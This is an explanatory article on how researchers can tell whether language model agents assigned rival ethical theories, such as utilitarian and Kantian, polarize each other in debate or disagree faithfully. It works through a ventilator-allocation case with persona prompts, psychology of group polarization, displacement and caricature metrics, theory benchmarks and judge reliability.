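# Mutual polarization between language model agents assigned rival ethical theories

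## Ethical theories as agent roles, and what mutual polarization means

Researchers who study moral disagreement in language models sometimes give two copies of one model different ethical theories to follow and let them talk. For example, they might tell one copy to reason as a utilitarian and the other as a Kantian, then have them discuss whether a doctor may move a hospital's only ventilator from one patient to another. The patient already on it has a 20 percent chance of surviving, and a patient who has just arrived would have an 80 percent chance.

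The two copies will probably disagree at the start, since utilitarians and Kantians often do. Talking might then move each agent further from the other, which is *mutual polarization*. Each might instead work out more carefully what its theory recommends and keep to that, or one might abandon its theory and agree with the other. Someone who sets up such a pair to see the real considerations in a hard case learns little if the agents escalate into slogans or agree out of politeness.

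### Making an ethical persona

An *ethical persona* is a role that a researcher gives a language model by instructing it to reason and speak as a follower of a named ethical theory. The instruction is usually in the system prompt, which is text that the model receives before everything else. The instruction can be one line, or a page that includes the theory's principles and a warning against compromise.

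*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the ordinary computer code that builds the prompts and keeps track of what has happened. In the ventilator discussion, the harness sends the model the utilitarian instruction and the case, and stores the reply in a transcript. It then sends the same model the Kantian instruction, the case and the transcript so far, and adds the new reply to the transcript. Once every agent has spoken, one *round* is over and the next begins.

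In the simplest version, neither agent carries anything from turn to turn except this text. Both are the same network reading the same transcript under different instructions. An agent's *stance* is the position it states on the question at issue, which researchers often score on a numerical scale. "The Kantian agent has hardened" therefore means only that the model produces a more extreme stance when given the Kantian instruction and a longer transcript, whether or not it believes anything.

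The exchange can be a debate or a negotiation. In a debate, each agent argues for its view of what is right, and the exchange can end with the two still disagreeing or with a judge picking a winner. In a negotiation, the agents have to produce something together, such as a ventilator policy for the whole hospital, and they are usually penalized if they fail. A Kantian negotiator can sign a compromise while still holding that part of it is wrong, so a concession in a negotiation is weaker evidence of a changed judgement than the same shift in a debate. Debates can instead exaggerate disagreement, because an agent that is trying to win has a reason to overstate its view.

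A persona also replaces a model's default behavior, which is to mix several ethical theories. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had three models from 2024 and 2025 work through moral cases in four steps, and used another model to divide 100 points among five ethical theories at each step. The leading theory changed in 55 to 58 percent of the moves from one step to the next, and only 16 to 18 percent of the answers kept one leading theory throughout. These figures probably overstate how much the reasoning shifted, because the leading theory often had only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small shift could change which theory led, and because one of the four steps told the models to consider multiple perspectives.

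In a separate test with six OpenAI models, Huang and colleagues made the models use a single theory in the same stepwise format, and accuracy on moral benchmarks fell from 60.8 to 53.4 percent. Accuracy here means agreement with the benchmarks' answers, and a faithful utilitarian or Kantian ought to disagree with conventional answers some of the time, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the models reasoned worse. The more useful lesson for paired agents is that an agent's first answer may only partly follow its assigned theory and still reflect the model's usual mixture of theories.

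### Four theories and their stereotypes

A utilitarian judges an act by its effects on everyone's welfare, counting each person equally. In the classic form described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is right if and only if the total good minus the total bad is greater for that act than for any alternative. With the odds above, and assuming that neither patient survives without the machine, moving it saves 0.8 lives in expectation and leaving it in place saves 0.2, so a textbook utilitarian moves it.

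Most utilitarians advise against calculating the outcome of every act and breaking any promise for a slightly better total, as the stereotypical utilitarian would. The online textbook chapter *Types of Utilitarianism* treats rules against lying and killing as guides that an act utilitarian should almost always follow, because following them leads to better outcomes. Hooker's *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* likewise argues that consequentialists should prescribe making decisions mostly by rules, and it distinguishes this decision procedure from the standard that makes an act right. Rule utilitarians go further and focus on the effects of types of action, such as killing or stealing, while act utilitarians focus on the effects of individual acts, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* explains.

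In the ventilator case, moving the machine gains 0.6 lives in expectation. Suppose word spread that doctors disconnect people in the middle of treatment, and so many sick people stayed home that 0.7 lives were lost for every transfer. Then a utilitarian would defend a firm rule against transfers and would sound similar to the Kantian.

Kantians start from duties that hold whatever the outcome. A person must act only on principles that everyone could consistently adopt as universal law, and must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Kant distinguished perfect duties from imperfect ones. Perfect duties, such as the duty not to make false promises, rule out particular acts. Imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others, require a person to adopt an aim but leave some choice about how, when and how much to pursue it. The stereotype of the Kantian as a rigid rule-follower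 with one fixed answer to everything leaves out this distinction. The stereotype does have some basis, since Kant defended in an essay the refusal to lie even to a murderer asking where a friend is hiding.

A Kantian can defend several answers, and "never" is only one of them. Many Kantians would reject disconnecting a patient who depends on the machine, because it looks like a breach of something the doctor owes that patient. But the doctor is not using the first patient as a tool, since the second would be saved just as well if the first had never come to the hospital. A Kantian could also accept a transfer policy that the hospital had announced to everyone before admission.

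A virtue ethicist in Aristotle's tradition asks what a person of good character and practical wisdom would do. Such a person usually aims at a mean between extremes, such as courage, which lies between cowardice and recklessness. The mean is the response that fits the situation, and it need not lie halfway between what two parties want. Aristotle also held that some acts, including murder and theft, are always wrong, so a virtue ethicist can be as absolute as a Kantian about them. Both points contradict the stereotype that virtue ethics yields only vague advice to be kind or a habit of splitting the difference. In the ventilator case, a virtue ethicist would probably care about how the doctor reaches the decision and tells the family, as well as which patient gets the machine.

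Care ethics grew out of work by the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings in the 1980s. A care ethicist begins with relationships and dependence, asking who needs what, who can respond, and whether the response meets the need. Later care ethicists, Joan Tronto in particular, applied the theory to institutions and politics, including how a society divides the work of caring. The stereotype of a care ethicist, who looks after the people nearby and lets feeling override fairness, leaves out this later work. A care ethicist can also ask about patients who have not arrived yet, and about the nurses who would have to disconnect the first patient.

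A model given only a theory's name could easily fall back on the stereotype. But a utilitarian agent is not a *caricature* just because it counts lives, since its role calls for that. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) offers a usable definition of caricature, though it studied models playing members of demographic groups rather than followers of ethical theories. Under this definition, a caricature must individuate, meaning that it differs recognizably from a default answer, and it must exaggerate the persona's distinguishing features more than a meaningful response to the topic would. A distinctive answer alone does not qualify, because people with different identities or commitments do give different answers. A portrayal that distorts its subject past recognition does not qualify either.

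In their example, GPT-4 was given the topic of computers and electronics, and it wrote about computers when playing "a person" but about identity when playing a nonbinary person. The ethical equivalent would be a Kantian agent that answers the ventilator question by lecturing on the categorical imperative and never discusses the patients. Cheng and colleagues also turned their two criteria into measurements, which are relevant to telling exaggeration from faithful disagreement.

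### Four ways an exchange can end

Mutual polarization requires the agents to change their positions, whereas an agent can be a caricature from its first sentence, even with nobody else in the conversation. Positions on the ventilator question can be placed on a scale where 0 means the doctor must leave the machine in place and 100 means the doctor must move it. Suppose the utilitarian, answering alone, starts at 70 and the Kantian at 30. The numbers below are invented to show four outcomes.

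| Outcome | Utilitarian | Kantian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual polarization | 70 → 85 | 30 → 15 | 40 → 70 |
| One-sided hardening | 70 → 85 | 30 → 30 | 40 → 55 |
| Stable disagreement | 70 → 70 | 30 → 30 | 40 → 40 |
| Convergence | 70 → 55 | 30 → 45 | 40 → 10 |

The utilitarian and the Kantian start with stances $u_0$ and $k_0$, and after $T$ rounds their stances are $u_T$ and $k_T$. The utilitarian's outward movement is $u_T - u_0$ and the Kantian's is $k_0 - k_T$. Mutual polarization requires both to be positive. Their sum is the change in the gap between the stances, but reporting only the sum would be a mistake because it can hide how each agent moved. If the utilitarian goes from 70 to 90 while the Kantian goes from 30 to 50, the gap stays at 40, which looks like stable disagreement even though the utilitarian has become more extreme and the Kantian more moderate.

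Two agents can converge by meeting in the middle or by one adopting the other's position entirely. The second case is a form of *drift*, an agent's loss of its assigned stance during an exchange. But an agent can also move toward the other's position for a good reason. A utilitarian who becomes more cautious about transfers after hearing that they would scare patients away from hospitals is still reasoning as a utilitarian.

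Moving apart is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the model's usual mixture of theories lowered the utilitarian agent's opening answer to 55, while the theory, applied to the facts of the case, supports about 80. An agent that moves to 80 under questioning has polarized and has also become more faithful to its theory. Distinguishing fidelity from exaggeration requires a benchmark worked out independently of the agents.

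A single number also combines three things that can change separately: the verdict (what the agent says the doctor should do), confidence (how sure the agent says it is), and rhetoric (how the agent words its answer). A utilitarian agent might say in round one that the doctor should move the machine, on balance and with regret, and in round four that leaving it in place would be monstrous. Its verdict is the same, and it might also give the same probability if asked. An agent can also change its verdict while using mild language. A reader of the transcript would notice the rhetoric first, but rhetoric is probably the least reliable of the three for judging whether the agent would now decide differently.

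### What happens when people discuss

The word "polarization" comes to this subject from psychology, where it usually means something else. In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, gave management students twelve problems about risk. In one, a man could leave a secure job for a new company, and the students named the lowest odds of the company's success at which he should go. They answered alone, then agreed on an answer as a group, then answered privately again. Sunstein (1999) recounts in *The Law of Group Polarization* that twelve of the thirteen groups chose more risk than their typical member had. When students answered privately the second time, 39 percent of the answers were riskier than the first time and 16 percent were more cautious.

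Other researchers soon found questions on which groups became more cautious, such as whether someone with severe abdominal pain should board a plane. In general, a group whose members already lean one way moves further that way after discussion, a pattern called *group polarization*.

Psychologists have two main explanations, and Sunstein reports strong support for both. According to the persuasive-arguments explanation, people respond to the reasons they hear. Members of a group that leans toward risk will mostly have thought of arguments for risk, and each knows some that the others don't, so discussion gives each member new arguments that mostly favor risk. According to the social-comparison explanation, people want to hold a certain position relative to others. Someone who wants to be bolder than the others, and learns that they are just as bold, has to take a bolder position. People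 do shift when they see only the others' positions, which supports this explanation, though the shift is about half as large as with discussion.

Both accounts lead to the same forecast for a like-minded group, but to different forecasts for a group with two opposed camps of similar size. If people mainly compare themselves with others, the camps should move away from each other. If they mainly respond to arguments, each camp hears reasons it lacked, and the gap should shrink. Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein built such groups in two experiments with 455 undergraduates, and the gap shrank. In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, they call the effect massive and report that the ordinary group shift also appeared but was small by comparison.

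Evidence from outside the laboratory is similar, though less dramatic. *Deliberative Distortions* covers 21 Deliberative Polls, events at which a varied group of citizens receive briefing materials and discuss public issues in small groups. Across 2,601 group-issue pairs, the groups did not routinely polarize and tended slightly toward moderation.

Findings on group polarization don't show that opposed agents will polarize each other. Brauer et al. (1995) distinguish group polarization from polarization due to conflict between groups. They also describe an experiment in which people discussed race with others of similar views, and the gap between high-prejudice and low-prejudice groups widened. That gap grew because each side talked among itself, whereas mutual polarization has to come from contact with the opponent.

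Predicting convergence from the student experiments would be nearly as hasty. The students were free to change their minds, while an agent told to remain a Kantian has been set up to resist persuasion. The amount of convergence also depends on the topic. According to Sunstein, opposed groups converged most on obscure facts, such as the US population in 1900, and least on well-known controversies such as capital punishment, where people had already heard most of the arguments. Two copies of one model are in a similar position, because each could have produced any argument the other makes about ventilators. If the comparison holds, arguments alone should not move them much closer together or further apart.

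One side's arguments may also be easier to make. Sunstein describes a study of mock juries in which discussion raised punitive damages whether the jurors had started high or low, apparently because calls to "send a powerful signal" were easier to make than calls for restraint. Appeals to the number of lives saved might have a similar advantage in the ventilator case, which could produce a lopsided shift not caused by rivalry.

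An older account of rivalry comes from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who asked in a 1935 essay (reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, Bateson, 1972) why groups in contact sometimes grow steadily more different. He named the process schismogenesis. In its symmetrical form, both sides respond to a behavior with more of the same, so each group's boasting drives the other to boast more. In the complementary form, the two sides behave differently and each reinforces the other's behavior. For example, assertiveness brings out submission, which invites more assertiveness. Bateson also described reciprocal relationships, in which the two groups swap roles from one occasion to the next, and thought that these do not tend to escalate.

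The forms map fairly well onto paired agents. Two debaters who answer every statement of principle with a stronger one are in a symmetrical contest and would produce mutual polarization. An insistent agent and an apologetic one form a complementary pair, in which one hardens while the other yields. A measure of the gap alone would miss this case. Negotiators who take turns conceding are closer to the reciprocal pattern, but Bateson thought reciprocity was a weak safeguard because nations in a rivalry gradually stop trading with each other.

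Bateson put more weight on other restraints, such as loyalty or opposition to something outside the relationship. A little contact of a different kind might also help, as when a squire plays cricket with the villagers once a year. The essay has little data, and Bateson wrote it to suggest problems for study. It suggests two hypotheses that experimenters can test on language models. Opposed agents may escalate when each replies in kind, and a shared task, such as writing one ventilator policy, may slow the escalation.

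## Telling exaggeration apart from faithful disagreement

If a utilitarian agent and a Kantian agent finish a debate about the ventilator far apart, that gap alone is not evidence of polarization. The two theories may really disagree that much about the case, and the agents may have been just as far apart before the debate. Working out how much of the gap the debate caused takes three comparisons.

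The *theory benchmark* is the verdict, or range of verdicts, that an ethical theory supports in a case, worked out independently of the agents. If the agents end further apart than their benchmarks, faithful disagreement can't fully explain the gap. The *solo baseline* is the answer an ethical persona gives before it meets any other agent. Any excess over the benchmark at that stage came from the model or the persona instruction, not the opponent. In a *no-discussion control*, researchers question the agents as often as in the experiment but let them hear no other agent. This identifies agents that change their answers simply because they are asked repeatedly.

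### A worked example

On a scale from −1 to +1, −1 means that the doctor must never withdraw the ventilator from the first patient, +1 means that the doctor may always do so, and numbers in between mean permission with more or fewer conditions. A utilitarian might be at +0.3 if it is unclear how many sick people would avoid the hospital after hearing about withdrawals. All the numbers below are invented.

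| | Utilitarian | Kantian | Gap | Increase in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory benchmark | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | |
| Solo baseline | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| No-discussion control | +0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| After discussion | +0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Writing $G$ for the gap, the excess over the benchmark splits into three parts:

$$G_{\text{disc}} - G_{\text{bench}} = (G_{\text{solo}} - G_{\text{bench}}) + (G_{\text{control}} - G_{\text{solo}}) + (G_{\text{disc}} - G_{\text{control}})$$

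The final gap exceeds the benchmark by 1.0. Of this, 0.4 was there before the agents interacted, 0.2 comes from repeated questioning and 0.4 comes from discussion. A researcher with only the benchmark would attribute the full 1.0 to the debate, and one with only the solo baseline would attribute 0.6 to it.

Any of the three parts can be negative. Suppose the agents start at ±0.5, finish the debate at ±0.5, and move to ±0.2 in the control. The debate kept the gap 0.6 wider than it would otherwise have been, even though the agents finished where they started.

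### What personas do before and without a conversation

The best evidence that personas exaggerate before they interact with other agents comes from simulated political surveys. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents and asked them to answer as those people. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one. Two separate samples of real people differed by less than 10 percent on the same measure. GPT-6.1-Sol, the frontier model in the test, produced the widest gap, so the problem isn't limited to small or old models.

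The wording of a persona strongly affects how much it exaggerates. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, also built personas from survey respondents. Before any interaction, the gap between the personas' warmth toward their own party and toward the other was 15 points wider than the gap among real people, on a 100-point scale. Deleting the lines about whom the persona loved and hated removed that excess. But the agents still credited their own party with every good trait and the other party with every bad one, and this eased only when the researchers also deleted the line naming the persona's party. No version of the persona matched all the real-world benchmarks.

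Something similar could happen with ethical personas. A researcher might adjust the Kantian instruction until the agent's verdict matched the benchmark, but matching one number wouldn't validate the persona, because the agent might still describe every utilitarian as a monster.

The control also matters because agents' stances change even without discussion. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric vehicles, a policy question rather than a clash of ethical theories. In the control, the stances of gpt-4.1 agents spread out over 20 rounds, while those of claude-opus-5 agents converged. Assuming that stances stay fixed without discussion would therefore have caused errors in opposite directions for the two models.

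The researchers point out that their control is limited because the agents in it also wrote no statements, so the difference between the two runs combines the effect of hearing others with the effect of composing one's own arguments. For an agent whose memory is a transcript, three rounds of its own speeches about duty might matter as much as anything the opponent said. A stricter control would have each agent write a statement every round and reread only its own.

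One answer from a model working alone is also a poor baseline. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three fairly small models three closely related questions about the same scenario, under the same ethical theory. They translated the answers into logical statements and checked each pair for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from negligible to 78 percent, depending on the theory and scenario. Some of the contradictions may be reasonable responses to slightly different questions, but it would be rash to treat any one answer as the model's utilitarian position.

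Personas are unstable even about simpler things. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) asked persona agents 50 questions, then repeated the first ten, which covered details such as age and number of children. They also checked the answers for contradictions and factual errors. None of the eight groups of agents was as consistent overall as 63 real people.

Averaging each agent's answers over many fresh conversations addresses this problem. If an agent's repeated solo answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, a single answer is typically off by as much as the effect of repeated questioning in the example above. Averaging 25 answers per agent cuts the standard error to 0.04 for each agent and about 0.06 for the gap between them.

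### Which agent moved

A gap that grows from 1.0 to 1.6 looks like mutual polarization, but one agent may have done nearly all the moving. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues summarize movement with three quantities, where $x_i(t)$ is the stance of agent $i$ after round $t$, $T$ is the last round and $n$ is the number of agents. *Mean displacement* is the average distance travelled:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i(T) - x_i(0)|$$

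*Sign retention* is the share of agents still on their original side of zero:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\operatorname{sign} x_i(T) = \operatorname{sign} x_i(0)]$$

*Dispersion* is the standard deviation of the stances at one moment, where $\bar{x}(t)$ is their average:

$$s(t) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i(t) - \bar{x}(t))^2}$$

With two agents, dispersion is half the gap. In the electric vehicle study, $x_i(0)$ is the stance assigned along with the persona. For ethical personas, the average of each agent's solo answers would be a better starting point, because otherwise $D$ includes exaggeration already present before the agents interact.

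All four of these invented debates start at ±0.5 and have a mean displacement of 0.3:

| What happened | Utilitarian | Kantian | $D$ | $S$ | $s(T)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both harden | +0.5 → +0.8 | −0.5 → −0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Mostly the utilitarian hardens | +0.5 → +1.0 | −0.5 → −0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Both soften | +0.5 → +0.2 | −0.5 → −0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| The Kantian changes sides | +0.5 → +0.5 | −0.5 → +0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

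Displacement alone can't distinguish any of the rows. Adding dispersion separates hardening from softening, and adding sign retention identifies the agent that changed sides. But the top two rows are identical on all three measures. To separate them, a researcher has to report each agent's outward movement, which is 0.3 for each agent when both harden, and 0.5 for the utilitarian and 0.1 for the Kantian when the utilitarian moves more. Whether the Kantian's 0.1 counts as movement depends on how noisy its answers are.

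Lopsided movement does occur. In one version of the electric vehicle debate, gpt-4.1 agents assigned to favor subsidies went from an average of +0.67 to +0.91. But the same agents ended up even more dispersed in the control, so the shift is not good evidence that debate radicalized them.

Sign retention is also crude near the middle of the scale. It counts an agent that moves from +0.05 to −0.05 as having lost its stance, but one that moves from +0.9 to +0.1 as having kept it.

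### Measuring caricature in the wording

Stances leave out how an agent talks. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues proposed a way to score text for the two parts of caricature, individuation and exaggeration. Applied to the ventilator case, their method would need three sets of answers, with 100 in each set in the original experiments:

- the Kantian agent answering the ventilator question
- "a person", with no further description, answering the ventilator question
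- the Kantian agent speaking with no topic given

The first step measures individuation. A program turns every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier then learns from 80 percent of the answers in the first two sets to tell the Kantian's answers from those of "a person". Its accuracy on the remaining 20 percent is the individuation score. If the score is around 50 percent, the classifier is guessing, and the procedure stops because answers indistinguishable from the default can't be caricatures.

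The exaggeration score starts with the words that statistically distinguish the Kantian speaking on no topic from "a person" speaking about ventilators. One list might contain "duty" and "maxim", and the other "oxygen" and "prognosis". The program averages the embeddings for each list and subtracts the topic average from the persona average. This gives a direction $V$ that points from ventilator talk toward generic Kantian talk. Cosine similarity measures how closely an answer's embedding lines up with $V$. If $c$ is the average similarity for a set of answers, the score is

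$$E = \frac{c_{\text{Kantian on ventilators}} - c_{\text{person on ventilators}}}{c_{\text{Kantian, no topic}} - c_{\text{person on ventilators}}}$$

A score of 0 means the agent sounds like anyone discussing ventilators, and a score of 1 means it sounds like a Kantian speaking generally, without a specific topic. If the three similarities were 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4, in the order they first appear in the formula, the score would be 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

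Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 with demographic and political personas. In interview-style prompts, the classifier recognized every persona more than 95 percent of the time on average, so individuation did not help rank them. Exaggeration varied more and was highest for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health. That is a reason to ask agents about a particular patient rather than about medical ethics. The method also missed some stereotypes. For example, simulated women who praised their new vacuum cleaners got low caricature scores, because talking about a vacuum cleaner can be on topic.

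Ethical personas are also hard to score because a Kantian needs words like "duty" and "consent" to discuss the ventilator properly, so a score of 0.5 could be exactly right. The fairest comparison is probably the score of a Kantian philosopher's answer about the same case. Cheng and colleagues studied single answers but suggested scoring each part of a longer exchange separately. If the agent's score rose from round to round while its verdict stayed the same, only its rhetoric would have escalated.

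*Shachi* (2025), a framework for building simulations out of language model agents, includes this scoring method as a reproduction test, but still applies it to single answers. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) measure whole populations in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*. They had models answer surveys as people from different countries, calculated how far each country's answers lay from the average of all countries, and divided the result by the same figure for real people. A result below 100 percent means the model flattened the differences between countries, and a result above 100 percent means it exaggerated them.

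The same model could exaggerate or flatten disagreement. Personas that mentioned only the country produced 184 to 501 percent of the real divergence, while detailed personas produced 14 to 59 percent. The details were drawn without regard to country, which probably explains some of the flattening. Even so, the detailed personas usually came closest to the real answers in country-by-country comparisons.

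Two pairs of agents can be equally accurate but disagree by different amounts. If the benchmarks are ±0.3, a pair that both answer 0 and a pair that answer ±0.6 are equally accurate, since every agent is off by 0.3. But the first pair doesn't disagree at all, while the second disagrees twice as much as the benchmarks do. In the worked example, the analogous ratio of the agents' gap to the benchmark gap rises from 167 percent for the solo answers to 267 percent after discussion.

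A ratio can also hide a reversal, as Chae and colleagues point out about their own measure. If the utilitarian answered −0.3 and the Kantian +0.3, the ratio would still be 100 percent.

### Building a theory benchmark

The discussion so far has assumed the ±0.3 values, but producing them is the hard part. One option is to have experts write criteria for good reasoning under each theory. *MoReBench* (2025) has 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 such criteria, written with the help of 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a critical flaw to +3 for an essential point, and a language model judges whether a piece of reasoning meets it.

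A companion set, MoReBench-Theory, has 150 cases, 30 for each of five theories, and the experts had to reason only within the assigned theory. Models averaged 65.9 out of 100 on Kantian ethics and 64.8 on act utilitarianism, but 58.0 on Aristotelian virtue ethics. Different cases and criteria may account for some of the difference. If the difference is real, a virtue ethicist agent could appear to be abandoning its theory when it is only applying the theory poorly.

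These rubrics grade reasoning and mostly leave the conclusion open. To check this, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the general cases, and the two sets scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55). So researchers can use a rubric to tell that an agent has stopped reasoning like a Kantian, but not to place the Kantian at −0.3. To do that, they would also have to ask experts in both theories for their stance on the same case.

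Scores also depend on how strictly the experts phrase their criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used language models to check 11,450 of the criteria against the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should fit most good answers. The models classified 44 percent as too specific and rewrote them, and the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Looser criteria will produce higher scores, so the rise doesn't prove that the originals were wrong. After the rewrite, even a model as small as Gemma 3 4B scored 89, which leaves little room for better reasoning to earn a higher score.

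An overly specific rubric would mark a legitimate but unusual Kantian argument as unfaithful. If the rubric stays fixed, changes in score between rounds are safer to interpret than the scores themselves.

Another way is to choose cases in which the theories demonstrably pick different options. Nokhiz and colleagues built scenarios around conflicts such as truth against consequences, where a strict deontologist tells a harmful truth and a utilitarian lies to prevent the harm. Sign retention is easy to interpret in a case like this, because an agent that crosses zero has given up its theory's answer. But if the theories belong at −1 and +1, the scale has no room for exaggeration. Cases in which the theories favor different options but fall short of the ends of the scale are better for measuring polarization.

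Researchers can also change the facts of a case and check whether the agent's answer changes as its theory requires. If they add to the ventilator case that transfers scare away so many patients that the practice causes more deaths than it prevents, a faithful utilitarian agent should oppose the transfer. An agent that still supports it is repeating a typical utilitarian position without applying the theory. Many Kantians object to disconnecting the first patient for reasons that don't depend on how many lives are saved, so a Kantian agent's answer should change much less.

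*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests models trained on texts revised to fit one ethical theory. The test uses general statements instead of cases, and specifies which ones a follower of each theory should endorse. For example, a utilitarian should reject the claim that one should always follow a precise set of rules even when that causes more harm, and a deontologist should accept that one should do the morally correct thing without considering consequences.

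Scoring agents against the answer expected of their theory is quick, but an agent could get full marks by imitating a stereotype of that theory. Rule utilitarians have a more complicated view of rules than the expected answer allows, and a Kantian who takes the duty to help others seriously has to think about consequences.

Comparing the agents with real adherents could help tell exaggeration from faithful disagreement. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) compared the survey answers of 277 philosophers with those of seven models imitating them, and found less variety among the imitations. One reason was that the models implicitly treated specialists in a field as holding very similar views. Asking a model what a Kantian would say is therefore a doubtful way to set a benchmark. Surveying actual Kantians would be better, though what they believe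 isn't always what their theory implies.

### Do theories settle the answer at all?

The obvious objection to a theory benchmark is that ethical theories don't fully determine verdicts. Kantians disagree about withdrawal, and a utilitarian's answer depends on disputed facts and on how welfare is counted, for example in lives or in years of life. Assigning the Kantian −0.3 implies a precision that no Kantian philosopher would claim, and calling the agent at −0.8 exaggerated might just be siding with moderate Kantians against strict ones.

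This objection is right about single numbers, but a benchmark can be a range. Suppose several experts agree that any stance from +0.1 to +0.6 is defensible for the utilitarian and any from −0.6 to −0.1 for the Kantian. In the worked example, the solo answers of ±0.5 are inside these ranges, the control answers of ±0.6 are at the edge, and the final answers of ±0.8 are outside by 0.2 on each side. The total excess falls from 1.0 to 0.4, but this smaller estimate is much harder to dispute. All of the remaining excess appeared during discussion.

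An agent can also become more extreme without leaving its range, as a utilitarian that moves from +0.2 to +0.55 does.

If experts accept anything from −0.9 to +0.4 as Kantian, the benchmark can hardly show that an agent has exaggerated. Researchers can narrow the range by stating the facts of the case and naming a version of the theory, as *MoReBench* does with Benthamite act utilitarianism. They should do this before reading any transcripts, because afterwards they could easily choose a range that makes the agents look faithful or absurd. If the range stays wide, comparisons with the solo baseline and the control still work, because neither depends on the theory. These comparisons can show that discussion drove the agents apart, but not that either agent went too far.

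### Model judges and questionnaires

Researchers rarely have people read every transcript, so another language model usually does the scoring. The judge in *MoReBench* had an F1 score of about 76 out of 100 for the category of answers it handled worst. F1 falls when a judge misses criteria that were met or marks unmet ones as met. Each case has more than 20 criteria, so random mistakes largely average out.

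A model judge's mistakes don't average out when they depend on style. Zhu and Lazar found that, for the same answers, a model judge marked human-written criteria as met 81.4 percent of the time and model-written criteria on the same or closely related points 89.4 percent of the time. If wording can shift a judge by eight points, heated language could too. A judge might find more "appeals to duty" in round four only because the Kantian agent is using more heated language about duty. The agent would then appear more faithful to its theory as the debate got worse.

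Human validation can also look stronger than it is. Huang and colleagues had a model divide 100 points among five ethical theories, and they reported an average cosine similarity of 0.859 between its scores and those of human annotators. But a scorer that ignored the text and gave every theory 20 points would still reach 0.82 against a human who assigned 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0. The model may still be a useful scorer, but the reported figure isn't strong evidence that it is. A judge would be more trustworthy if researchers shuffled the rounds, removed the persona labels and had people score a sample from every round.

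Asking the agents directly avoids the judge and brings other problems. In the electric vehicle study, agents rated six statements from 1 to 7, three favoring subsidies and three opposing them. With equal weights, the stance would be

$$x = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} s_k \cdot \frac{q_k - 4}{3}$$

where $q_k$ is the rating and $s_k$ is +1 for a favorable statement and −1 for an opposing one. An agent that agrees with everything scores 0, which stops flattery from passing for conviction. It also gives that agent the same score as a real moderate, so the individual ratings are worth checking.

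The six ratings were highly consistent with each other, which would be reassuring in people, but models are often too consistent. Bang and colleagues found that simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that models can match average human answers well but get the correlations between answers wrong. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) examines the same issue in 28 models. An ethical persona might answer all six questions from the name of its theory alone, in which case six ratings are hardly more informative than one.

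An agent's questionnaire answers may also differ from the decisions it would make. A researcher could instead present a series of ventilator cases in which the second patient's chance of survival rises from 20 to 100 percent, and record the chance at which the agent first permits the transfer. If the utilitarian agent's questionnaire score rises from +0.5 to +0.8 during a debate but it still first permits the transfer at 60 percent, the debate has probably changed only how the agent describes its stance.

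## How persona and debate instructions build in opposition

A researcher can make two agents end a debate far apart by telling them to. Suppose the Kantian agent's prompt tells it to concede nothing to a utilitarian, and it still opposes moving the ventilator after five rounds. Because the agent was following its instructions, its firmness is not evidence that utilitarian arguments make Kantian agents hold their views more strongly.

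Few prompts are this blunt. More often the opposition comes from several smaller requests, and some of them look like ordinary rules of debate.

### From a theory's name to a request to win

The examples below are invented, for a Kantian agent in the ventilator case.

| Layer | Example | What it builds in |
|---|---|---|
| Theory's name | "Reason as a Kantian." | The model's picture of a Kantian, stereotypes included |
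| Principles | "Never treat a person merely as a means." | The considerations that come up first |
| Tone | "Be blunt about weak arguments." | Harsher wording |
| Forbidden arguments | "Do not appeal to the number of lives saved." | Silence on the other side's main point |
| Order to rebut | "Answer every claim your opponent makes." | Disagreement in every turn |
| Order never to yield | "Do not change your position." | A fixed verdict |
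| Request to win | "Convince the judge that you are right." | A reason to overstate |

Only the name and the principles in the instructions describe an ethical theory. Kant's ethics doesn't require a person to be blunt or to refuse to reconsider a case, so an agent could ignore the instructions about tone, rebuttal, yielding and winning and still be a faithful Kantian.

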